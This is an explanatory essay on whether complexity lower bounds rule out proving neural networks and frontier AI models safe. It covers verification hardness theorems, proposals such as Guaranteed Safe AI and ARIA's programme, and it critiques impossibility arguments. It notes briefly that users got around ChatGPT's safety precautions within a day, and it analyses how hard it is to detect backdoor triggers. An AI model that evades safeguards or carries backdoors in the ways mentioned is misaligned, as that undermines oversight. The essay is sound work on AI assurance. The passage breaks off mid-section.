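# Whether complexity lower bounds rule out verification-based assurance for frontier AI models

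## What does it mean to prove an AI model safe?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to microchips and critical software. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI, and some want it to become the basis for trusting the most capable ("frontier") models. Verification-based assurance is confidence based on such a proof, or on another certificate that an outsider can check, rather than on passed tests.

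A safety proof is appealing because it would cover even the inputs that nobody thought to try. Testing can find failures, but it cannot show that none are left. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and that users got around its safety precautions within a day.

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, and its theorems show that deciding whether a neural network behaves well on every input is hard in a precise sense. Some researchers conclude that safety proofs for models with billions of parameters are hopeless. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which property one wants to prove and what one wants to prove it about.

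### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. Theoretical work usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network consists of many such units arranged in layers. Large language models use a more complicated design, the transformer. The hardness theorems mostly concern ReLU networks, but verification is at least as hard for any class of networks that includes them.

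It is probably better to prove narrow properties of such a function than to try to prove that it does its job. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, called the latter unrealistic, since nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. Researchers instead aim at properties that they can write down. One is robustness, which means that a small change to an image should not change the label that the network gives it. Another is that a collision-avoidance network for aircraft should turn the aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

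A specification puts a property of this kind into exact form. It fixes which inputs count and which outputs are acceptable. For Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, both halves are lists of linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 for an input or y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 for a pair of outputs. The claim to prove is a universal property, a claim about every input in the set. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reduces most such claims to one line:

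for all x in C, f(x) ≥ 0

Here C is the set of inputs and f is the network, with the output condition encoded in its last layer. A counterexample is an x in C for which f(x) is negative. If there is none, the smallest value of f over C is the margin, which measures how far the network's worst output is from violating the condition.

For a language model, C can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, and real prompts are often much longer. No one can check them one at a time, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once.

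A verification algorithm is sound if it never certifies an unsafe network, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). Any two of these are easy to achieve together. An algorithm that rejects every network is sound and tractable, one that approves every network is complete and tractable, and one that checks every case is sound and complete but may take too long to finish. The hardness theorems concern the combination of all three. Usage varies a little. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) calls a verifier complete if it always either proves that the property holds or finds a counterexample.

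In practice, researchers would sooner give up speed or completeness than soundness, as the scoring at the field's annual competition shows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and nothing for running out of time, but loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

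### A network with two units

A very small case shows what the work consists of. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that the specification requires f(x) ≤ 1.5 everywhere on this square.

The method that needs the least computation tracks ranges of values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first unit lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second unit, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is sound, but because it is above 1.5, it doesn't show whether the network is safe or unsafe. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both units depend on the same difference and so cannot both reach 1 at once.

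Splitting the square into two cases recovers that fact. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit gives 0 and f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₁ < x₂, the first unit gives 0 and f(x) = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the square, so f never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 at (1, 0). The specification therefore holds with a margin of 0.5. If the limit had been 0.9, (1, 0) would have been a counterexample, which anyone could have confirmed with a line of arithmetic.

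Branch and bound computes bounds on the output and splits the problem into cases wherever a bound is too loose. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines this method with fast ways of computing bounds. The number of cases can grow too large to check, because each unit is either on or off. Forty units allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a frontier model has vastly more than 40 units.

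Better bounds can make splitting into cases unnecessary, though. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting x₁ − x₂ for z in one unit and x₂ − x₁ in the other gives two bounds that add up to exactly 1 everywhere on the square, which proves the true maximum without any splitting. So the number of units determines only the worst case, and the work a proof actually takes also depends on the network, the margin and how good the bound is. *Fast and Complete* relies on the same observation. Finding the exact minimum of f is hard in general, but a sound lower bound is easier to get and is enough whenever it is at least zero.

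### One bad input against all the good ones

Proving a safety claim requires an argument that covers every input, because a single counterexample refutes it. Complexity theorists have terms for this asymmetry between proof and refutation.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every yes-answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does some input lead to a forbidden output?" is such a question, because the evidence is the input itself, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in an earlier version of this argument, because inputs are real numbers and may take infinitely many digits to write down. They showed that if a bad input exists, then one with a manageable number of digits exists too. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and the search for a bad input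 becomes a linear program. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and a linear program that has a solution always has a short one.

The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short evidence. "Is every input safe?" belongs there because one unsafe input proves that the answer is no. The obvious proof of a yes lists all the on-off combinations with a bound for each, and that list can be exponentially long. Sometimes a far shorter proof exists, as it did for the two units. But if NP and coNP are different classes, as complexity theorists generally assume, then some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. A more capable AI system could help find a short proof if one exists, but it couldn't help if every proof is too long to write down.

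The hardness theorems are proved by reduction. A reduction is a fast procedure for translating every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast method for the second problem would also solve the first. The usual starting point here is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula such as "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes "not", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or", because it equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if none is. If the network adds up the results for a formula with k clauses, its output reaches k exactly when all the clauses are true. The specification "the output stays below k" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. (The full construction needs extra units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1.)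 A fast, sound and complete verification algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This makes verification NP-hard. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. It rules out an efficient algorithm that is right on all instances, but most instances may still be easy. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) pointed out in *Provably safe systems* that by 2000 engineers were routinely checking chip designs with solvers for logical problems of this type. The theorems don't establish whether trained networks are more like the chip designs or the hard instances.

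### What the proposals ask for

The broadest proposal for verification-based assurance is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the rejection of sequences that could help to make a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the AI system has to verify for each sequence that the risk stays below a set bound.

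A safety proof needs a world model because people care about outcomes. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. But errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of one in a thousand per step over a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent.

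"Guaranteed" covers more than one kind of evidence here. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof concise enough for humans to read. Ordinary testing and automated attack sit in between. They count levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the special case where that bound is zero. They also allow the verifier to check the system's individual outputs instead of the system itself. A theorem about the difficulty of proving universal properties of networks does not automatically apply to probability bounds or to checks on individual outputs.

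Tegmark and Omohundro propose using proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. They want computer hardware to run only software that has such a proof. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI system, but checking it takes little computation, and even a hostile system cannot prove something false. They expect that the powerful software running under this regime will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy" for easy verification. Neural networks would discover the algorithms and proofs, and conventional code would implement the algorithms. Their plan therefore avoids verifying a frontier model itself, but it requires extracting what the model has learned and rewriting it as code, which may or may not be feasible.

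The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has been testing the idea since 2024 in a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a plan to fund specialised machine-learning work because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, reported that £18 million had moved from machine learning to verification tools and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. According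 to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding, of which £22 million goes to eight projects on proofs for production software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

Complexity theory was not why ARIA changed direction, but Ammann grants that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Her alternative is a neural certificate, a compact object that an AI system finds by training and a small, trusted program checks. The classic model is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system runs, which shows that the system will settle down.

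### Six kinds of safety claim

People who say that an AI model is provably safe, or never could be, may be making any of at least six different claims.

1. All inputs to a model. No prompt of any kind makes the model produce, say, a recipe for a nerve agent. This is the universal property at full strength.

2. A small set of inputs. No slight change to the pixels of one particular photograph of a stop sign makes the network see something else. The claim is still universal, and the set is still far too large to list, but it covers only a tiny neighbourhood.

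3. A failure rate under a distribution. On requests like those that users actually send, the model fails less than once in a million times. Such a claim tolerates rare failures, and it lapses if the requests change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car whose good record stops being informative once human drivers start to behave more aggressively around it.

4. One output. This program, which the model has just written, never reads memory that it should not. The proof concerns the program, however the model came to write it.

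5. The software around the model. The code that confines the model, or that controls its access to other systems, has no exploitable flaw of a given type. Proofs about ordinary code have become much cheaper: Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

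6. Effects in the world. Nobody comes to harm through the model's advice. A proof would need a world model that covers the people who receive the advice, and a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede is difficult to write.

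## Which verification problems are hard, and on what assumptions?

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Later theorems extend the result to very small networks, to approximate answers and to properties other than robustness. Nearly all of them depend on an unproved assumption, usually P ≠ NP. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a stronger assumption that some of them use.

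Some of the theorems show that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-hard, and others show that deciding whether there is none is coNP-hard. An algorithm that answers one question also answers the other, so the difference does not affect running times.

### From logical formulas to networks

Katz and colleagues used the reduction from 3-SAT outlined earlier, in which the network's output counts the true clauses. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 complicate the reduction. If every input is ½, "not" also gives ½ and the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so a naive network counts every clause as true even if the formula has no solution.

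*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a construction that avoids this. For a variable A with input z, two units compute 2z − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, to represent "A". Two more compute 1 − 2z with the same cut-offs to represent "not A". At most one of these values can be above zero, so no input counts as both true and false. For each clause, the network adds the three corresponding values and caps the sum at 1. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 then never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output is therefore m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 if it has none. With n variables, the network needs 4n + 2m + 1 units, so its size grows in proportion to that of the formula.

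Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also hard for networks whose weights and constants are limited to one negative number, zero and one positive number.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in any layer. A network this narrow has to store a long string of bits in the digits of a single number. Binary digits don't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because a ReLU network is continuous and so can't compute a leading digit that jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. The proof instead uses base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers with different leading digits. Most numbers are then not valid codes, but a verification problem covers a whole box of inputs,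 including the invalid ones. One of the network's four values is therefore a flag that rises above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and never falls back.

### A network whose maximum is the largest cut

Another short reduction starts from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. A cut splits the points into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut with more than t edges is NP-complete.

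Take a graph with n points and m edges, give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges ij

Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2m units, and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1. With a single edge, it is the two-unit network from the previous section.

The maximum of f equals the size of the largest cut. With all inputs except xᵢ held fixed, f is a sum of absolute values plus a constant, so it is convex in xᵢ and is largest at 0 or 1. Moving xᵢ to the better of these two values therefore never lowers f. Doing this for each input in turn makes every input 0 or 1 without lowering f. At such a corner, |xᵢ − xⱼ| is 1 if the two points have different values and 0 if they have the same value, so f equals the number of edges between the points with value 0 and the points with value 1.

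So the specification "f(x) ≤ t for every x" holds exactly when no cut has more than t edges. A fast, sound and complete verifier could find the size of the largest cut by trying t = 0, 1, …, m. Proving an upper bound on the output is therefore coNP-hard, and it is coNP-complete because a single input with f(x) > t refutes the bound.

For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, because two of the three points must be in the same group. Tracking ranges through the six units gives only f ≤ 6. Applying the better bound from the two-unit case to each edge separately gives f ≤ 3. Proving f ≤ 2 requires considering all three edges together, using the fact that the three pairwise differences between three numbers add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest. In a large graph, many odd cycles can overlap, and no one knows an efficient way to account for all of them together.

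If a graph has no odd cycles, the problem is easy because some cut contains every edge, so the edge-by-edge bound of m is exact. Any limit below m/2 is also easy to settle, because a random split cuts each edge with probability ½, so the largest cut has at least m/2 edges. The hard cases all involve graphs with odd cycles and limits between m/2 and m.

The maximum always occurs at a corner, so restricting the inputs to 0 or 1 doesn't change it. The hardness therefore doesn't come from real numbers or infinite precision.

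### When an approximate answer is enough

An engineer can often accept a loose bound if it stays below the limit. In 1995, Goemans and Williamson published a polynomial-time method that computes an upper bound on the largest cut and overestimates it by at most about 14 percent. A verifier that uses this bound is sound and fast, and it certifies every cut network whose true maximum leaves that much room below the limit.

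Håstad later proved that guaranteeing an error below about 6 percent is NP-hard. Between 6 and 14 percent, the answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, Khot's 2002 proposal that even rough solutions to a certain kind of constraint puzzle are NP-hard to find. Khot and three colleagues showed that if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better bound than Goemans and Williamson's unless P = NP. The conjecture is now a theorem with an AI-generated proof, which the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch discussed in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). So if P ≠ NP, 14 percent is the smallest error bound a fast verifier can guarantee for cut networks.

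The proof of the conjecture doesn't change the picture for ReLU networks in general, because a stronger hardness result already applied to them. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. For example, one unit can be added to the cut network so that it computes ReLU(f(x) − t) for a whole number t. The new network's maximum is 0 if no cut has more than t edges and at least 1 otherwise. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million would have to distinguish these two cases, so it would decide whether some cut has more than t edges.

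Bournez and colleagues studied an absolute tolerance instead. Their verifier must distinguish networks where some input brings the output within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks where every input keeps it more than 2δ away. In between, it may give either answer. The problem is still NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer, and for all common smooth activation functions, including GELU, which many transformers use. However, δ is part of the problem instance and can be extremely small, so the theorem does not by itself rule out fast verification with a tolerance of, say, one percent of the output's range.

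### Few inputs and few layers

The reductions from 3-SAT and largest cut need many inputs. High-dimensional data such as images may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, so it matters whether verification becomes easy when there are few inputs.

Froese and colleagues study whether a ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers (of which ℓ − 1 are hidden) and n units ever has a positive output. Verification means proving the opposite, that f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere. The obvious method is to list all the regions on which the network is linear and solve one linear program for each. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most about nᵈ regions. Further layers divide these again, for a total of about n^((ℓ−1)d).

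This takes polynomial time if both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. Fixing only the number of inputs isn't enough, because with no limit on depth the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. A polynomial running time can still be impractical. With five inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, nᵈ is 10¹⁵.

An algorithm that runs in time F(d) · nᶜ, where c is a constant and the number of inputs d affects only the factor F(d), would be much better. For n = 1,000 units and d = 10 inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵈ · n³ is only about 10¹². Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues showed that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. They translated the problem of finding a clique, which is a set of k points in a graph that all have edges to one another, into a network whose number of inputs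 grows only in proportion to k. Finding a clique is the model problem for a class called W[1], and theorists generally assume that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable (written FPT ≠ W[1]). Each additional layer moves verification at least one step further up a hierarchy of classes that starts with W[1].

The same paper contains an exception for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. For these networks, one standard measure of how fast the output can change as the input changes can be computed in polynomial time. Restricting the shape of the function can therefore help even where restricting its size does not.

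### Other properties and other models

People might also want to prove properties other than robustness. Wurm classified several security properties of ReLU networks and found that most are exactly as hard to verify as ordinary verification properties. Three examples, all coNP-complete, are checking that a private part of the input has no influence on the output, that raising an input never lowers the output, and that changing a protected attribute such as sex does not change a decision.

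Searching for backdoors is harder than checking robustness. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes the network misbehave on every input that contains it, so the verifier must decide whether there is a pattern that works for all inputs. Wurm showed that when the set of possible trigger values is finite, this problem is complete for a class one level above NP and coNP. No method can solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless complexity classes that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

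Verification also becomes harder when the weights are uncertain. A radiation fault, a deliberate bit-flip or imprecise analogue hardware can change a stored weight slightly, so one might want a proof that covers every weight within some range. Each unit then multiplies two unknowns instead of an unknown and a constant, and verification involves systems of polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Wurm proved that looking for a violation is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and theorists suspect that it is larger. The result holds even for networks without ReLU units, where each unit passes on its weighted sum, although the standard verification problems for such networks are easy when the weights are known. It also holds when the range for each weight is narrow.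 For ReLU networks, deciding whether the safety claim is true is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

Deployed models often run on quantised weights, which have few bits. As the cut network shows, this does not remove the hardness. If the specification is a set of linear inequalities and each number has a manageable length, a bad input is still short evidence, so the search for one remains in NP. Richer specifications can make verification harder. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification is a formula about bit vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

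Running a network repeatedly has a larger effect on difficulty. Suppose a controller's output becomes its next input, and the question is whether some starting state leads to a forbidden region within T steps. For ReLU networks with four units per layer, Bournez and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on how T is specified. If T is no larger than the problem description, the question is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, a short description can specify an exponentially long run, and the question is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on T, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This is because a small network run repeatedly can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will reach a given state. The simulation needs exact arithmetic. With a fixed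 number of bits, the controller has finitely many states, so the question is decidable.

Transformers follow a similar pattern. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied transformer encoders that read a whole text and accept or reject it. They proved that, with idealised arithmetic and no limit on text length, it is undecidable whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable, but still NEXP-hard in some settings. A real language model also has a limited context window, and if the window's full length counts towards the size of the problem, the search for a bad prompt is again in NP. This search is also NP-hard in general, because transformers contain layers of the same kind as the networks above.

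### What the results assume

These theorems rule out fast algorithms under different assumptions, which the table lists.

| Property | Models | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at most t on a box of inputs | ReLU, one hidden layer, weights −1, 0, 1 | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| No input in a box reaches a forbidden region | ReLU, four units per layer | coNP-complete (Bournez and colleagues) | P ≠ NP |
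| Output never positive, for few inputs d | ReLU, fixed depth | no F(d) · nᶜ algorithm (Froese and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Output never positive, for few inputs d | ReLU, fixed depth | listing regions is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |
| Safe for all weights in a range | ReLU | ∀ℝ-complete (Wurm) | P ≠ NP |
| No forbidden state within T steps, T in binary | ReLU run repeatedly, four units per layer | no polynomial-time algorithm (Bournez and colleagues) | none |
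| No forbidden state ever | ReLU run repeatedly, four units per layer | undecidable (Bournez and colleagues) | none |

The entries marked "none" are theorems that depend on no unproven assumption. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP take more than polynomial time and that some questions are undecidable. Both results hold whether or not P equals NP.

P versus NP is still open. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect a human or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. His colleague Scott Aaronson is less sure about the timing. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists have long regarded as a warm-up for it. The next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*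 (2026), Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. It had been 97 percent before AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and 95 percent afterwards.

A proof that P ≠ NP would make the conditional results on NP-hardness unconditional, but it would not make any particular network harder to verify. Fortnow points out that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. How long safety proofs must be depends on a separate question, whether NP equals coNP.

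### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial time for 3-SAT, but it leaves open how much more time is necessary. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a much stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on some formulas with n variables. Hundreds of lower bounds in computer science depend on ETH.

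On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow gave its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every constant c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and counts the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a similar result. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By late November there was also an 18-page human-readable proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026)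 pointed to in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

For network verification, the main result to lose its support is the claim by Froese and colleagues that listing regions is essentially the best possible method. They had shown that, under ETH, the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs d, as in nᵈ or n^(d/10), which rules out n^(√d). Their conclusion could still be true even though its premise has been refuted, and nobody has published a faster general algorithm for verification with few inputs.

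Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a hypothesis by Stefan Szeider that would restore Froese and colleagues' bound for verification. The hypothesis concerns finding cliques in graphs whose points form a k × k grid, and the new algorithms are not known to contradict it. It would again rule out clique algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than k. This limit would carry over to verification because the networks Froese and colleagues built have a number of inputs proportional to k.

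Any claim that verification takes time 2^(cn) in the worst case has also lost its support, and it is now false for some cut networks. An edge between points A and B corresponds to two clauses, "A or B" and "not A or not B". Both are true if the points are in different groups, and exactly one is true if they are in the same group. The largest number of clauses that can all be true is therefore the number of edges plus the size of the largest cut. According to *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), the refutation directly implies an algorithm faster than 2^(cn), for every c > 0, for maximising the number of true clauses whenever that number is at most proportional to the number of variables. Graphs in which the number of edges is proportional to the number of points meet this condition, so a subexponential algorithm can verify their cut networks.

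The NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and W[1] results do not depend on ETH. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], but Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as a sound starting point and recovers many older lower bounds from it.

A slightly weaker version of the exponential bound survives as well. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that lower the exponent from L, the length of the formula, to a fixed smaller power such as L^0.99. The new algorithms save less than that. Brunner and colleagues proved that a reduction from 3-SAT carries this limit over to other problems, with an exponent that depends on how much the reduction enlarges the instance. The number of units in Wurm's network is proportional to the size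 of the formula, so under the Satisfiability Hypothesis no algorithm can verify every ReLU network with u units in time 2^(u^0.99). For a billion units, u^0.99 is still more than 800 million.

### Why a subexponential algorithm may not help

An algorithm can be much faster in the limit without being faster on any input that will ever exist. For a billion variables, the factor log log n / √(log n), with logarithms to base 2, is about 0.9. If the constant hidden in the O-notation were 1, the running time would fall from 2 to the power of a billion to 2 to the power of 900 million. Halving the exponent would require 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

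The real algorithm improves on exhaustive search only for far larger inputs. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published the day after OpenAI's announcement, calculates from the paper's own parameters when the algorithm stops trying every assignment. For the version with the best running time, this happens only at 2^131071 variables and clauses (a billion is about 2^30). On any formula that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

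Translating a network into a formula would also cancel the theoretical speedup in many cases. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several graph problems whose natural encoding uses about n · log n variables. The new exponent is then larger than n, so checking 2ⁿ cases directly would be faster. A formula for a neural network has to represent the arithmetic behind every weighted sum. When each unit has thousands of incoming weights, this takes far more variables than there are units, whereas splitting on which units are on or off produces at most 2ᵏ cases for k units.

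3-SAT itself is also unlikely to become easier in practice. The solvers that engineers use for chip designs rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these solvers.

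## How is hardness turned into a case against provable safety?

Since mid-2025, several papers have used hardness theorems to argue that nobody will ever prove a powerful AI system safe. They differ in detail, but together they make an argument with five steps:

1. A system that could cause a catastrophe has to be safe on every input, or on so nearly every input that the difference hardly matters.
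2. Knowing that it is safe requires a verification method that is sound, complete and tractable.
3. No such method exists, because verification is coNP-complete for neural networks and undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs.
4. Tolerating rare failures, or limiting the system to finite hardware, does not remove the obstacle.
5. Therefore nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe.

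Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives the fullest defence of the first step. Risk analysts often accept an accident that kills N people only if its frequency F satisfies F · N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1, so more harmful accidents must be rarer. If more capable AI systems can do more harm, the failure rate society tolerates must approach zero. Yao expects a limit of one failure in a billion decisions, but calculates that even this would be too lax, because a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days.

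*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents the second and third steps most clearly, as a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Solvers that work through every case lack tractability, tools that compute quick bounds lack completeness, and benchmark scores lack soundness. Agarwal draws a milder conclusion than Yao, who calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible (partly because nobody can write down all the rules, which is a separate objection). Agarwal uses the trilemma to show which partial guarantees remain, and argues that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties it lacks.

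If P ≠ NP, the trilemma is correct for ReLU networks, since it restates the NP-hardness of verification. The problems are in what the papers add to the trilemma and in how they then reach their conclusion.

### Tolerating rare failures

Yao proves hardness with a policy that reads its m-bit input as an assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula. The policy acts safely if the assignment makes the formula true and unsafely otherwise. It is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. If only one assignment makes the formula false, the policy fails on one input in 2^m, the smallest possible failure rate above zero. A verifier that can distinguish this rate from zero would decide whether the formula is always true, so the theorem also covers any tolerance below 2^−m.

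Yao concludes that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The opposite is true, because the theorem covers only tolerances below 2^−m, which shrinks as the number of input bits, m, grows. This limit is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ for m = 29 and 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for m = 30, so the theorem covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ only up to 29 input bits. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For a system that reads prompts of 100 word fragments, or about 1,560 bits, the theorem covers only tolerances below about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

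Giving the policy one extra input bit extends the hardness result to larger systems. When the bit is 0, the policy tests the formula as before. When it is 1, the policy fails on a fixed set of inputs just large enough to use up the tolerance. A single assignment that makes the formula false then pushes the total over the limit, so deciding exactly whether the failure rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ is coNP-hard for large m too. But the two cases now differ by a single input out of 2^(m+1), and engineers don't need to tell them apart. Random tests can distinguish failure rates that differ by a factor of two, for example, and the number of tests needed depends on the failure rate, not on the size of the model.

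A low failure rate under random testing is weaker than a property that holds for every input, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. The original theorem, with zero tolerance, is the relevant one for claims that must hold against attackers.

### Do safe networks have measure zero?

Yao also claims that safe networks are impossible to find, let alone verify. According to Yao, the parameters of robustly safe ReLU networks form a set of measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao concludes that random initialisation will never produce such a network and that training will almost surely miss them all.

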